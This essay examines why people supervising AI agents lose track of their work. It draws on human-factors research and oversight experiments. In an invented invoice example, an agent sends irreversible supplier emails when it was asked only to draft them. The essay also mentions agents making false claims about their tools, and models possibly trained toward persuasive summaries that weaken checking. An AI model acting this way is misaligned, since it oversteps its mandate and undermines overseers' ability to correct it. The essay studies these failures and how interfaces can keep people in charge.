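# The cognitive gap between people and autonomous agents at work, and how interfaces can keep people in charge

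## What the cognitive gap is

The cognitive gap is the difference between what a person needs to know to direct an AI agent well and what she knows at that moment. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a code editor or email, without instruction at each step. The person who gave it the task and answers for the result is its supervisor, whether or not she watches it work. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have worked on the same problem since the 1980s, mostly for pilots and plant operators. People who use agents for desk work now face it too.

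There is no agreed definition of an agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its Claude models, defines one as any AI system with tools that let it take actions. That includes a program that makes one lookup and stops, which leaves a supervisor very little to lose track of. The cognitive gap arises only when an agent takes many steps and its supervisor is absent for most of them.

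A person reads a chatbot's answer before deciding what to do about it, but an agent can act before the person has read anything. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at OpenAI, studied the use of Codex, the company's agent for programming and office work. Their paper, *The Shift to Agentic AI*, reports that people mostly ask Codex to carry out work, such as fixing a program, drafting a document or analysing data. *From Task to Intentionality Automation*, a paper on the human side of such systems, describes a user who manages outcomes and constraints and leaves the individual steps to the machine. Leaving the steps to the machine becomes a problem when one of them matters.

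### An example: 400 invoices

In an invented example, a finance officer at a manufacturing firm has 400 supplier invoices, a list of the quarter's bank payments, and a quarterly report due by the end of the day. She has an agent that can read the accounts and send email from the department's address. In one sentence, she asks it to match the invoices to the payments and write to suppliers about any discrepancies. Then she starts writing the report.

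The agent pairs 352 invoices with payments of the same amount and reference. In 31 further cases, the payment is less than £20 short of the invoice. The agent attributes these shortfalls to bank charges and counts the invoices as matched. The remaining 17 invoices have a larger difference or no payment, and the agent begins writing to those suppliers, sending one email every two minutes. When the officer looks up from her report, forty minutes after typing her request, the agent has sent six emails and has eleven left to send.

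A panel beside her document has the agent's trace, the record the agent shows of its plan, actions, stated reasons and sources. The top line reads "383 of 400 matched", and several thousand more lines are below it. She also has control channels, which are ways of changing what the agent does. She can edit its plan, refuse it permission to send, pause it, or undo a match, but she cannot undo an email that a supplier has already read. Anthropic gives an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action, and estimates that 0.8% of the actions in its sample of agent traffic were irreversible. Irreversible actions are rare in the officer's case too, seventeen emails among many hundreds of small operations, but they are the ones she would most want to know about beforehand.

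The trace and the control channels are of little use without each other. A user needs the trace to know when to press the pause button, but even a perfect record of the emails is little help if she can't hold the next one.

### Four things she may not know

She may not know what the agent has done. The top line shows 383 matches but leaves out the six emails and the fact that 31 of the matches rest on an assumption.

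If she digs and finds the 31, she may still not know why the agent counted them as matched, and without the reason she has nothing to check. Once she learns that the agent blamed bank charges, she can look for cases where that explanation fails. There are four, all from one packaging supplier in the same town, and each payment is exactly 2% short, which is not how banks charge. The supplier raised its prices in the spring, and the firm has kept paying the old ones. The officer would recognise this at once because she remembers the letter announcing the rise.

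She may not know what comes next. The email after next will go to a steel supplier whose contract the firm's purchasing manager is renegotiating this week. Nothing has gone wrong there yet, so even a complete record of the past would not warn her.

And she may not know what the agent took her request to mean. By "write to suppliers" she meant drafts, for her to look over in the afternoon. The agent read it as an instruction to send. By "discrepancies" she meant overcharging, while the agent included every difference of £20 or more, even where her own firm had simply forgotten to pay. This kind of ignorance is probably the hardest to notice from inside the trace, because each step can be correct given the reading, and the stated reasons will all hang together. Ordinary speech leaves a lot open. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RELIC*, a paper on a system in which agents run a software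 team, point out that "I do not trust this result" may be a request for more evidence, whereas "always review these changes" may lay down a policy for all later work. Somebody, or some program, has to decide which kind of order the person has given. (Whether the agent should have sent anything without asking is a further matter, of initiative and authority: who makes the next move, and whose decision stands.)

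The officer could know almost any combination of the four without knowing the rest. She could know every action the agent took but not why, or know its plan for the next hour without knowing that the plan is based on a misreading of her sentence.

She also does not need to know much of what the agent did. For example, the order in which it opened the invoices does not affect her decisions. The definition compares what she knows with what she needs to know to direct the work, so she can close the gap without knowing everything. If she had to know everything, delegating the matching would save her little work. But what she needs to know changes as the work goes on. She did not need to know about the £20 tolerance, for instance, until it caused the agent to pass over a price rise.

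### Three levels of situation awareness

Human-factors researchers call this knowledge situation awareness. Mica Endsley, an engineer in the field, first formally defined it in 1988. Her model, which most later work starts from, divides it into three levels.

The lowest level is perception of the relevant facts. The officer reaches it when she sees that 31 matches carry a tolerance and that six emails have gone out. The next level is comprehension, which means putting the facts together and understanding what they mean for her goals. She reaches it when she sees that four shortfalls of exactly 2% from one supplier amount to a missed price rise, which will recur with every order until somebody corrects it. The highest level is projection, which means predicting what will happen in the near future. She reaches it when she sees that, at one email every two minutes, the steel supplier will receive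 a complaint within about four minutes, in the middle of a negotiation.

Each level depends on the one below. She cannot work out what the four shortfalls mean if she has never seen them, and she cannot foresee the email to the steel supplier if she does not know that the agent is sending emails. The levels match the first three kinds of ignorance in the example fairly well. How the agent interpreted her request fits less well. It could count as comprehension, but it should be treated separately because an officer who types a sentence with "discrepancies" in it leaves the agent much more to interpret than a pilot who sets a heading leaves the autopilot.

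Critics have called the concept of situation awareness circular, because we infer that someone lost it from her mistake and then explain the mistake by the loss. The same criticism would apply to the cognitive gap if bad outcomes were the only evidence for it. We can avoid this by asking people about the state of the work before anything has gone wrong and checking their answers against the record. For example, we can ask how many emails have gone out, why the agent accepted the short payments, and which supplier is next.

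In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much programming agents' reports convey about their work. They wrote 4,799 questions about the facts, failures, risks and decisions in the agents' work on 37 tasks. A language model scored 52.0% on the questions when it had read only the user's instructions and the agents' reports, and 92.7% when it had the full record. In one case, an agent working on Django, a widely used web framework, found conditions under which a password change could cause a server error on the user's other devices, but its progress reports did not convey them. Because the readers in this study were models with no other work to do, the scores reflect what the reports contained. A finance officer with a deadline would presumably take in less.

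### Representation mismatch and temporal mismatch

Even a complete trace can fail the officer in two quite different ways.

Representation mismatch means that the trace presents the agent's state in a form the person cannot readily understand. The several thousand lines in her panel hold file names, match scores and records of each tool the agent used. Everything she needs is there, including the four short payments, but to find it by searching she would already have to know most of what she is looking for.

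A better display can fix this. Suppose the panel shows a short summary instead. The agent has accepted 31 invoices with small shortfalls, four of them from the same supplier, and attributes the shortfalls to bank charges. It has sent six emails and has eleven left to send, and the summary names the next three suppliers. She reads this in a minute and fully understands her position. She then rings the purchasing manager to ask whether a complaint to the steel supplier would do harm, and the agent sends the email during their four-minute call.

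She now faces temporal mismatch, in which the agent moves on faster than the person can deliberate, even when the display shows its state clearly. Her knowledge was accurate when she finished reading but out of date by the time she decided. An even better summary might save her another half minute, but it would not shorten the phone call.

Conversely, giving her more time may not help her understand what the agent did. If she pauses the agent as soon as she looks up, it will send no more emails and she can take all afternoon to review its work. But if she has only the raw trace to read, she may spend the afternoon on it and still miss the price rise. The pause also delays harmless work along with the harmful.

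Both terms come from Du and colleagues, who arrived at them when four members of their own team tried two interfaces to a group of agents. The clearer interface made the work easier to follow, but the agents still moved on while the testers were deliberating. Four testers are too few to show how large either problem is. The distinction doesn't depend much on this test, though, because the invoice case also shows that making the agents' work easy to understand is different from giving people enough time to think about it.

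### What the gap is not

The gap depends on how much of the work the person has followed, not simply on whether the agent is more capable. A club chess player can follow a grandmaster's game, given the moves and some commentary, without being able to find any of the good moves herself. A grandmaster who arrives at move thirty and sees only the clocks knows less about that game than a club player who has watched from the start. In the invoice example, the officer is very likely a better bookkeeper than the agent, but she doesn't know what it did because she was writing a report.

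The experiment by Xu and colleagues supports this reading, since the reader's score changed by 40.7 points depending on what it was shown, while its ability stayed fixed. Ability still matters, because some work, such as a long mathematical proof, rests on reasons that the supervisor could not follow however much time they had. A fuller trace will not be enough in those cases. No improvement in the display would remove this limit on supervision, so it makes sense to treat it separately.

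Distrust is different from the cognitive gap. The officer may trust the agent entirely and know nothing about what it has done, which is roughly where she stood after forty minutes. Or she may have followed every step and distrust it for good reasons. Evidence that should raise her trust can leave the gap just as wide. If she learns that the agent gets 99% of matches right, she can expect about four errors in 400 invoices, but she still won't know which four.

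Finally, the agent lacks knowledge about her and her firm. It never saw the letter about the price rise and doesn't know that a negotiation is under way. This problem is common in practice. Anthropic found that people most often interrupted Claude Code, its programming agent, to supply missing technical context or corrections, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Claude classified the reasons itself, so the percentage is approximate. Giving the agent access to the firm's correspondence might well prevent the email to the steel supplier, but the officer would know no more about the other sixteen. The two kinds of ignorance make each other worse, since she holds the fact that the agent lacks and will only think to mention it if she can see that it is about to matter.

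### Why longer runs widen it

If the agent stopped after every invoice, the officer could never be more than one decision behind. After forty minutes she is behind by 383 matches, a rule about shortfalls that she never approved, and six emails. Later steps also depend on earlier ones. To judge whether an email should have been sent, she must first work out how the agent decided what counted as a discrepancy, so she has to review the decisions in roughly the order the agent made them.

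Endsley stated the general point before language-model agents existed. Her "automation conundrum", as the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) quotes it, is that the more automation a system has and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. She considers a system more automated if it runs for longer or carries out longer sequences of tasks. The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness and skill that leaves a supervisor slow or unable to step in when automation fails.

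Most stretches of unattended agent work are still short. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, and the median in early 2026 was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of stretches ran for more than 45 minutes in early January, up from under 25 minutes at the end of September, and then shortened somewhat. The amount of work people can hand over has grown since. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents completed an estimated 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours on their own in October, up from 13% in March. An agent may finish such a task much faster than a person, and most of a day's decisions can then pile up while its supervisor is at lunch.

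## Why supervising automation erodes understanding

A supervisor who has been away can review half a day of an agent's decisions if she knows the job well and remembers how things stood when she left. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation erodes both kinds of knowledge. She wrote mainly about process plants, where an operator watches a control system and takes over when something goes wrong. Designers often automated work because they thought people were unreliable, but they still relied on people for the tasks they could not work out how to automate.

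### Bainbridge's argument

Her argument has four premises.

1. Automation takes over the routine work.
2. The person keeps what is left, which is mostly watching the machine and stepping in when something unusual happens.
3. People get their skill, and their sense of how things stand at the moment, from doing the routine work.
4. Unusual situations demand more skill than ordinary ones.

It follows that the person is least prepared when the work most needs her.

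The first premise fits a plant better than an office. A plant's designers decide in advance what the machine will do, whereas a person working with an agent chooses what to hand over from day to day, and she may well keep the parts she enjoys and hand over the hard ones. But if agents fail mostly on hard tasks, people still end up with those tasks, because someone has to finish them. OpenAI estimates that its agents complete about a third of the longer research tasks on their own, which implies that people still work on the rest.

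The second premise depends on how reliable the machine is. Bainbridge noticed that operators who deal with alarms all day get plenty of practice, so the most successful plants, where operators get less, may need to spend the most on training. Similarly, someone whose agent goes wrong every morning is unlikely to forget how to do the work, but the risk grows as the agent improves.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which covers three kinds of knowledge. One is manual skill. An experienced operator needs very few adjustments to move a process smoothly to a new level, while a beginner overcorrects and makes the output swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may handle the plant like a beginner. When the output starts to swing, he also finds it hard to tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged his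 correction.

Desk work involves little manual skill, but it needs long-term knowledge of how things behave. People most easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned by running the process by hand, and that later generations would not have the same skills. The finance officer in the invoice example can recognise that a price rise explains four short payments because she remembers the supplier's letter. A successor who has only watched an agent match invoices may not know that such letters matter.

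The third kind is knowledge of the present state of the work, which Bainbridge calls working storage. An operator controlling a plant keeps in mind the predictions and decisions he has already made about it, rather than the raw readings. This knowledge takes time to build, so manual operators would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to step in immediately must act without that knowledge.

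The fourth premise is usually true, since a person rarely needs to take over unless something has gone wrong. It matters less when a process is simple and inexpensive to shut down, and Bainbridge advises shutting such a process down automatically. An aircraft has to keep flying, but many office agents can be paused for an hour while somebody reads up on what they did. In an office, her argument is therefore mostly about whether the supervisor can still judge the work, even with plenty of time.

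Bainbridge also worried that if a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, nobody can verify its decisions as it makes them. A supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable. And if the firm installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why the supervisor's judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

### How people lose track

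Several different things produce the out-of-the-loop problem, and they work at very different speeds.

Supervising automation erodes understanding partly because it shifts people from active to passive processing. Someone who has to choose between two routes compares them and tends to remember what she compared, while someone who watches a machine choose can skip the comparison. Giving the watcher a manual task doesn't necessarily help. Bainbridge remarks that operators made to keep a log, an old method, can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

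Falling vigilance is a shorter-term failure of attention. Experiments from around 1950 showed that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge concluded that an alarm has to detect rare faults, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm breaks. Falling vigilance matters only for someone who is trying to watch, and the finance officer's attention was on the report she was writing.

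After a long run of good results, people become complacent and check automation less. This can be reasonable, because if the last two hundred checks found nothing, their time is better spent elsewhere. The National Academies describe a related "multitasking effect". Automation is often meant to free people for other tasks, and those tasks then compete with it for their attention.

Losing feedback can mislead even someone who is paying attention. An automatic controller that compensates for a growing fault keeps the readings normal until it can no longer compensate. Bainbridge calls this camouflage, and she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. An agent that attributes short payments to bank charges and counts the invoices as matched has a similar effect, because the total at the top of the panel makes the accounts look healthier than they are.

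Skill fades much more slowly than awareness of what the agent is doing. The officer can lose track of her agent in forty minutes, but she won't forget bookkeeping that quickly. The best evidence that skill fades without practice comes from studies in which people periodically took the task back from the machine. According to the National Academies, they stayed more engaged and kept more of their skill, so lack of practice was probably part of the problem.

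### The experiments

In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the out-of-the-loop problem by having people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists. Depending on the level of automation, the system gave no help, gave advice, acted with the person's consent, acted unless the person vetoed it, or acted entirely on its own. After the system failed, the experimenters timed people's decisions without it.

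People with lower awareness of the situation took longer to decide after the automation failed. Those who had kept more control over the decisions lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the loss most likely came from the shift from active to passive processing. Their navigation task makes this plausible, but it was short and done in a laboratory, so it provides little evidence about skills that people acquire over years and lose over months.

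*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and David Kaber, reports a later experiment that divided the work more finely. Thirty people did a control task in which either the person or the computer might monitor the displays, generate options, select one or carry it out. Having the computer carry out the action made it harder for people to recover when the automation failed. The overall amount of automation was a poor guide to recovery in this experiment, so it evidently matters which part of a job the machine does.

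A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Its main result was that more automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails. Three of its four authors later restated and defended this result, which they call the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*).

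The meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by outcome, then measured how well the rankings agreed on a scale from −1 to 1. More automation went with better routine performance (0.51), but also with worse performance when people had to take the task back (−0.34) and lower situation awareness (−0.29). The benefit is therefore better established than the harms. Performance after taking the task back got worse with more automation in five of the nine experiments that measured it. Situation awareness fell in five of eleven experiments, showed no effect in four and rose in two.

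The harm looked much larger in the six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. The figure for recovery in this group was −0.90, but only two of the six appear to have measured recovery, and the researchers chose this dividing line after seeing the data. If the result holds, it is a serious warning about agents, which choose actions all day. The evidence justifies more experiments but is too weak to base workplace design on.

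### The challenge from control rooms

Most of these experiments used students, who had usually practised the task for a few hours at most. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning looked separately at the four studies of military personnel, air traffic controllers or airline pilots. None had found a loss of awareness, and the only one that measured recovery after a failure found no effect. Jamieson and Skraaning thought the meta-analysis might predict results fairly well for simple tasks, but they objected to applying it to complex work.

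Jamieson and Skraaning had also run a much more realistic test of their own, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). They put licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant and had them carry out procedures on the pressure relief system, by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, but there was no measurable change in their workload or in their performance when something failed.

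Wickens and colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal. Their first objection was that in the simulator a valve had failed to close, while the computer system supporting the crew kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the support system itself breaks down or gives wrong advice. A crew with a working support system might well handle a broken valve better than a crew without one, but that wouldn't show how they'd cope if the system failed.

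They also doubted the measure of awareness, which tested whether operators knew which readings were important at a given moment. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare the two halves of the trade-off. With eight crews in each condition, it may also have been too small to detect a difference. Crews reported worse out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance had not changed.

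The objection about the valve is the most damaging, because it means that the study did not test Bainbridge's case, where the person has to manage without the machine. The self-ratings are weaker evidence, since crews may simply have reported what they expected. But the reply does not rescue the lumberjack effect for expert work, and Wickens and colleagues accept that its application there remains open. Balfe, in *Impact of Automation*, gives some further reason for caution. In that experiment, also in a complex control setting, workload fell as automation increased, even in disrupted phases, and performance varied least between people at the highest level. (A disruption to the work need not be a failure of the automation, so the same difficulty may arise.)

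A supervisor of AI agents resembles the students in some ways and the nuclear crews in others. The finance officer is an expert in accounts, as the crews were in their plant. But the crews' computer followed written procedures they already knew, while her agent decides how to match invoices, and she has probably had no training in how it fails. So the laboratory results are probably a better guide to her knowledge of the agent than to her knowledge of bookkeeping.

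### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigators' final report, published in 2012, describes how ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was on a rest break. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. The crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

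Much of this fits Bainbridge's argument. Autopilots normally fly airliners at cruising height, so pilots get almost no practice flying by hand there. The investigators found that neither co-pilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. The two men had to take over suddenly, with little time to work out what was happening. The failure had also removed the computer's usual protection against a stall, so the aircraft behaved differently from what they were used to.

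Automation doesn't explain everything, though. The autopilot's failure was obvious, as Bainbridge thought failures of automatic systems should be, and the pilots responded within seconds, so falling vigilance is a poor explanation. The stall warning added to the confusion. It stopped when the measured speed became very low and started again when the pilot lowered the nose, so the correct action seemed to set it off. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and flown on safely. Automation probably made a bad response more likely, but we can't tell from one accident how much, because we don't know what pilots with more practice would have done in the same situation.

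### From autopilots to agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". Reliable oversight takes attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the subject, and they argue that long use of AI systems weakens all three. This implies that a firm could start with a competent supervisor and end up with an incompetent one without changing anything else.

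Some of the evidence concerns agents in particular. In research on experienced developers, participants treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and became mentally distant from the code they had to review. Developers have also written about how dull it is to approve one step after another. In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, agents' reports contained answers to only about half of the questions about their work, so someone who reads only the reports starts with large gaps in their knowledge. So there is fair evidence that supervisors of agents lack current knowledge of the work, but much less evidence that supervising agents made them worse at judging it.

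To find out whether people have lost a skill, testing what they can do without the AI is more useful than measuring their brain activity while they use it. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But people who hand over the effort of writing would presumably show less brain activity linked to writing, whether or not they had lost the ability.

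Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin ran such a test at Anthropic and published it in 2026 as *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 programmers, mostly junior, to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without help. The group that had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the group that had not. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill a person most needs when checking a machine's code. The assistant also did not make people reliably faster. People who asked it for explanations tended to learn more than those who simply had it write the code.

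This is good evidence that people can finish a task with AI help and learn less from it. It supports Bainbridge's worry about the next generation of operators more than her worry about the present one, because the participants failed to gain a new skill rather than losing one they already had. It also covers only a single short session with a chat assistant. To show that supervising agents erodes skill, researchers would have to follow experienced supervisors for months, compare them with similar people who do the work themselves, and test both groups on work the agent got wrong. Until then, the claims that experts lose skill by supervising agents and that they recover worse from a failure after a long run of success are inferences from older automation.

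Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the damage could also spread from the person to the agent. Developers often train language models on people's feedback. A tired supervisor approves whatever sounds fluent, and if the developer counts her approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. These would make the next supervisor's checking worse and her approvals less informative. Each step is plausible and could happen without anyone intending the result, but Mitchell and colleagues present the loop only as a possibility and do not measure it. A developer could interrupt it by checking approvals against the real quality of the work.

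### Will people adapt?

One objection is that people will get used to agents, much as they learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete. On this view, the findings describe a transition, and designing for it as though it were permanent would be a mistake.

Mitchell and colleagues give three replies. First, a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions the user has to authorise, and keeping track of a plan in progress is harder than judging a page. Second, reports of fading attention are already accumulating. Third, agents are changing too quickly for people to adapt in time, partly because some improvements make certain errors worse. They cite research in which better reasoning came with more false or invented claims about the tools an agent uses.

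The first reply is the best of the three. The second does little to answer the objection, because we would expect reports that people struggle now whether or not they adapt later. The third is uncertain, because a better agent may also make fewer errors for people to catch.

Someone who has supervised an agent for a year will probably know where it tends to fail and can check those places first. But she can't learn from errors she never discovers, and knowing where the agent fails doesn't replace the practice she has given up. The finance officer might learn that her agent is careless about small shortfalls and still, after three years without matching an invoice herself, fail to recognize 2% as the packaging supplier's price increase.

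## Why people feel vigilant while missing errors

A supervisor can miss the packaging supplier's price rise even when she checks the agent's work. Suppose the finance officer compares 20 of the 383 matched invoices with their payments and finds nothing wrong. She asks the agent to check the rest, and it reports no errors. Half an hour later she signs off the accounts, feeling that she has been careful. But the price rise affects only four of the matches, so a random 20 had about a one-in-five chance of including any of them. The agent checked the rest using the same assumption about bank charges that caused its original errors.

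*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of oversight that are easy to confuse. Perceived oversight is a person's own sense of how carefully and successfully she has checked. Behavioural oversight is the checking an onlooker could observe, such as opening files, running tests and asking questions. Effective oversight is checking that finds and corrects faults. The officer felt careful and did a fair amount of visible checking, but her oversight was not effective.

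### An experiment with hidden defects

Dissanayake and colleagues first interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools. Some had deliberately skipped checking work they thought unimportant. Others had realised only later that they had stopped paying attention, in one case after an AI cited an article that did not exist. People can't report a lapse they never noticed, so the researchers set up an experiment in which they knew where the errors were.

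Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each did six short programming tasks with an agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced correct code once, code that visibly failed once, and code with a silent defect once, meaning an error that triggers no failed check or other visible warning. Participants had to get the code through a set of automatic checks before handing it in, and the code with silent defects passed them. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code was correct. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent.

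Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. After each task, they rated their confidence that their solution met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained (79%), they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

One task was to calculate members' bills from a list of charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code would not necessarily expose this error. A test with a cancelled charge, though sensible, would give the correct bill. But a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see that the balance was not zero.

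The researchers traced how far people got in each of the 71 tasks with a silent defect.

| Where the checking ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made only generic checks, such as rerunning a supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the actual defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect without managing to fix it | 4 |
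| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 65 of the 71 tasks, people checked more than they had to, so laziness explains little of why they missed errors. But their checks were often unlikely to find the fault. One participant ran the test cases and the required checks, and reported that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

People's sense of how thorough they had been was more informative than their confidence. Sixteen participants caught one of their two silent defects and missed the other. On average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, out of 5, on the task where they caught it. So a supervisor who feels she has checked less thoroughly than usual may well be right. (Finding a defect might also make people feel thorough afterwards, which would exaggerate the difference.)

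Tasks in which people caught the defect took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 when they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone to correcting the defect and testing the correction, so the difference doesn't establish that five more minutes would have helped the others catch it. People who caught the defect also spent more of their time not typing (62% against 43%), presumably reading or thinking. Recordings of gaze and heart rate gave no reliable sign of whether someone had caught a defect.

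### Who caught the defects, and when

Beginners fixed 17% of their silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but we would expect this trend, since people have to think of refunds before they can test them. Experience with agents made no measurable difference, which is weak evidence against the hope that people will learn to supervise agents simply by using them, although 36 people are too few to rule out a small effect.

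Participants also did better in the second round, after the researchers showed them their results from the first. They recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%, but were no more likely to go beyond the required checks, so their checks were probably better targeted. The feedback may have caused the improvement, but everyone received it, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of practice or suspicion. One participant said the results suggested that "there might be a trap in the questions". Supervisors at work seldom learn which errors they missed.

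A visible failure may have made people more alert for a short time. When the silent defect came directly after one, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks (50%). When a correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9%). Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure prompted closer scrutiny and that a single success undid the effect, though they call this suggestive because the 11 tasks came from only six people. People also fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If the extra alertness had merely worn off, detection should have returned to roughly that level. It fell much lower, so chance or something about those six people probably accounts for part of the contrast.

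The tasks were short and the researchers planted the defects. Some participants said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. The share of people who fixed a defect ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the overall figure of 39% reflects which defects the researchers chose and is a poor basis for estimating how often supervisors miss errors in real work.

The finding about confidence is probably more robust. Average confidence was about as high on the hardest task as on the easier ones, and other research supports this finding. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 programmers to judge assertions, which state what must be true when a program runs. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, with similar confidence in both cases. Plain-language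 explanations did not help overall. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that a new display of an agent's work raised people's confidence but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

### Automation bias, complacency and calibrated reliance

Human-factors researchers describe two ways of trusting a machine too much. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion and discount evidence against it. Complacency is checking too little because the machine seems reliable. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues write that wrong advice from the machine triggers automation bias, while failing to notice that advice is missing reflects complacency.

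The officer shows automation bias if she sees that a payment is exactly 2% short and accepts "bank charges" as the explanation despite the supplier's letter. She is complacent if she never opens that invoice because nothing in the panel draws attention to it. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) ties complacency to competing tasks, such as her quarterly report.

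Neither complacency nor automation bias fits the programming experiment very well. Participants had one task at a time and usually did some checking, so most of them were not complacent in this sense. Five participants produced evidence of the defect and handed in the code anyway. Those cases look more like automation bias, but the participants may just have misread the output. Participants who made generic checks had no contrary evidence to discount. They were trying to check but didn't know what might be wrong.

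Trusting a machine too little is also a mistake. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, distinguish misuse, in which people rely on automation inappropriately, from disuse, in which they reject its capabilities. Calibrated reliance avoids both because a person relies on the machine as much as its ability at the task warrants. *The more you know* (2019), a study of automated driving, gives the example of distrustful drivers who keep control of the car although the automation could drive more safely. An officer who found one bad match and redid all 400 by hand would make a similar mistake.

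A supervisor whose trust in the agent is well calibrated knows how much of its work to check but not which parts, so she can still accept wrong matches.

### Is it rational to check less?

The people who checked little may have been sensible, since checking takes time and the agent is usually right. Some of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed reasoned this way about unimportant work. Five studies with 731 participants, cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026), also suggest that people weigh the effort of checking. In these studies, explanations reduced overreliance, the acceptance of an AI's advice when it is wrong, only if verifying the answer took less effort than working it out.

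Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out when this reasoning holds. Suppose that an agent's draft contains a defect with probability *q*. If there is a defect, it takes *κ* minutes on average to find and *R* minutes to repair. A defect that escapes costs *c* minutes later on. Lijo assumes that the chance of still not having found a defect falls exponentially with time, so that after *V* minutes it is e^(−V/κ). Another minute of checking is worth it as long as it saves more than a minute on average:

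q × (c − R)/κ × e^(−V/κ) > 1

At the start, *V* is zero, so checking is worthwhile only if *q* is above the threshold *q*₀ = *κ*/(*c* − *R*). Above it, the best checking time is *κ* ln(*q*/*q*₀).

In Lijo's example, a defect takes five minutes to find, ten minutes to repair, and ten hours to fix if it escapes. Checking is then worthwhile only if the agent's error rate is above a threshold of 5/590, or about 0.85%. A person whose agent makes an error in 5% of drafts should check each one for about nine minutes, but if the agent errs in 0.5%, she should not check at all. As long as the agent's error rate is above the threshold, the best policy lets defects through at a constant rate of 0.85%. A better agent therefore saves her time but doesn't reduce defects in the finished work until its error rate falls below the threshold.

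So checking less can be rational, but only if the supervisor knows the stakes and the error rate. The stakes vary a lot within one job. A wrong match may waste a few minutes of the officer's firm's time, while a complaint to the steel supplier could damage a negotiation. The consequences also often fall on somebody else, so a worker can save her own time by checking less while the firm bears the harm.

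The error rate is hard to establish. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.85%, a reviewer would need to audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no defects. Underestimating the rate is also worse than overestimating it. Suppose the agent in Lijo's example is wrong in a tenth of its drafts. Someone who believes it is ten times more reliable saves about 12 minutes a draft on checking and repairs, but the defects that escape turn this into a net loss of 33.5 minutes. Someone who believes it is ten times less reliable loses only seven minutes.

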